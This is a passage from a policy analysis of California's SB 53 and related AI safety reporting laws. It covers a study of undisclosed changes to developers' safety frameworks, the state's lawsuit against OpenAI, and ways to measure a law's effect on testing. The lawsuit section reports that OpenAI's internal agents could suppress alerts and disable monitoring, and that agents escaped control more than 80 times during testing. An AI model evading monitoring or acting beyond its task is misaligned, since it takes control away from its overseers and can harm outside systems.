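The complaint seems strongest on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework reportedly has no separate assessment of that risk, so a reader can't simply translate its ratings into the missing level. But OpenAI tested Astra for related behavior, including whether it would attack systems outside its task. The company may have run relevant tests without drawing the conclusion it promised in its framework, or it may have drawn one and not published it.

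The Midas Project could find this gap by reading published documents, but it could not tell whether OpenAI had tested too little.

The advocacy group ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Outsiders may have even less information in the EU, where the public may see only a summary of each report.

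### Changes to developers' promises

A developer can reduce its obligations under SB 53 by revising its safety framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how openly developers revise their frameworks. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the threshold for a test, the strength of a commitment or the consequence of a result.

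For eight of the revisions, the developer had published a changelog or announcement. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The reader would not learn this for 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). This measure is strict, because it includes 134 changes for which the accounts mentioned the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed. The accounts contained no hint of the other 118 changes (30% of the 392).

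Some of the changes directly concern testing. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as "substantially accelerating" AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later removed the figure and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its policy left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this.

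Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a promise. The share falls to about 48% when 173 new commitments are included, so the figures don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. There is better evidence that developers were less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, they did not identify 70% of the weakened promises and 52% of the strengthened ones.

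Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. Their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed with the final codes about whether an account fully or only partly identified a change. On a sample of 50 items, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the disagreement changed the overall rate by only a few points.

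#### Did openness improve after SB 53?

Zhu compared revisions before and after January 1, 2026, when SB 53's duty to justify material changes took effect. The share of unidentified changes rose from 60% to 67%, but the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and their rates, calculated from Zhu's counts, moved in opposite directions:

| Developer | Unidentified changes before 2026 | Unidentified changes in 2026 |
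|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% of 79 | 67% of 86 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% of 32 | 48% of 27 |
| Both together | 61% of 111 | 63% of 113 |
| All developers with an account | 60% of 153 | 67% of 239 |

For these two companies together, there was almost no change. Zhu makes no causal claim, and a handful of revisions couldn't support one.

The comparison may also include documents that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's separate SB 53 compliance framework has an itemized changelog and a commitment to justify changes within 30 days, which closely follows the law's wording. The law therefore probably influenced how Anthropic documents changes. But Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

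xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including one between December 2025 and June 2026 that made 44 material changes. This would have violated SB 53 only if xAI counts as a large developer and the law covers the revised document.

Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has sometimes gone further by publishing a marked-up copy of the whole text. In the one such revision that Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted two. Zhu's proposed rule would make it easier to notice when a developer dropped a promised test, but wouldn't prevent it.

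### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint concerns how safely OpenAI tests its models, not how thoroughly. Bonta's office alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

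California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could count violations differently, and the court order and surrender of profits it requests could matter far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

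The case shows how a developer's reports of bad results can be used against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

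Other developers could conclude that publishing less is safer, although that has its own legal risk, because Bonta also accused OpenAI of lacking transparency and making misleading statements. The lawsuit could lead developers to contain their tests better, or to run fewer of the tests most likely to cause an incident. It is too early to tell which they will do.

SB 53's effects may also take time to appear. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after the law passed, treats several basic choices as still important to the law's success, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

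### How to measure a law's effect on testing

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a reporting requirement on how much developers test. Testing could have increased because models became more dangerous, or decreased because developers released models more often. A before-and-after comparison would attribute either change to the law.

Researchers usually measure a law's effect by comparing companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are unlikely to allow this comparison, because the same few developers will probably fall under all three and they generally release the same model throughout the country. The reporting duties start in different years, with Illinois's last, in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, but a company that already reports in California can't serve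 as the unregulated comparison for New York.

Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, if enough of them trained models above the computing threshold. At present there are probably too few such companies.

A more practical design would compare different tests within the same company. SB 53 covers assessments of catastrophic risk, but GPT-6 Astra's system card also includes tests of health advice, which the law has little to do with. If a developer spent 60% more staff time per release on biology and cyber tests after the law took effect, and 40% more on health tests, the 20-percentage-point difference would be an estimate of the law's effect.

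That estimate would be too high if the developer had moved staff from health tests to biology tests, or if biology and cyber risks were growing faster for other reasons. Researchers would need several years of earlier data to see whether the two kinds of testing normally grew together. Those data would have to end before July 2025, when the European Commission published the code of practice, because developers could start preparing then, before the duties applied.

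Researchers would also need the developer's internal records. A law can lead a developer to publish tests it was already running, so the number of published tests could rise without any increase in testing. The records should include attempts, elicitation methods, staff time and abandoned tests. Illinois's auditors might be able to collect this data from 2028, but they will be checking whether each company complies with its framework and may not need all of it.

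A regulator could get stronger evidence by telling a randomly chosen half of developers, before each release, that it would inspect their full test records, then comparing their testing with that of the others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* cites research by Vinten and colleagues, who found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. AI developers might do the same, or they might avoid tests whose results they would not want an inspector to see.

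Drug and chemical companies have had reporting duties for much longer than AI developers, but their circumstances differ. Drug companies need trial results to get their products approved, so a duty to publish those results is less likely to stop them from running trials. Chemical companies are a closer parallel. American law requires them to tell regulators about information pointing to a substantial risk, and, like an AI developer in California, a chemical company that never ran a study may have nothing to report. But chemical companies can use established toxicity tests, which makes it easier to compare how thoroughly two companies looked for risks. A study of AI developers would first need a way to measure how thoroughly each developer tried to elicit dangerous capabilities from its models.
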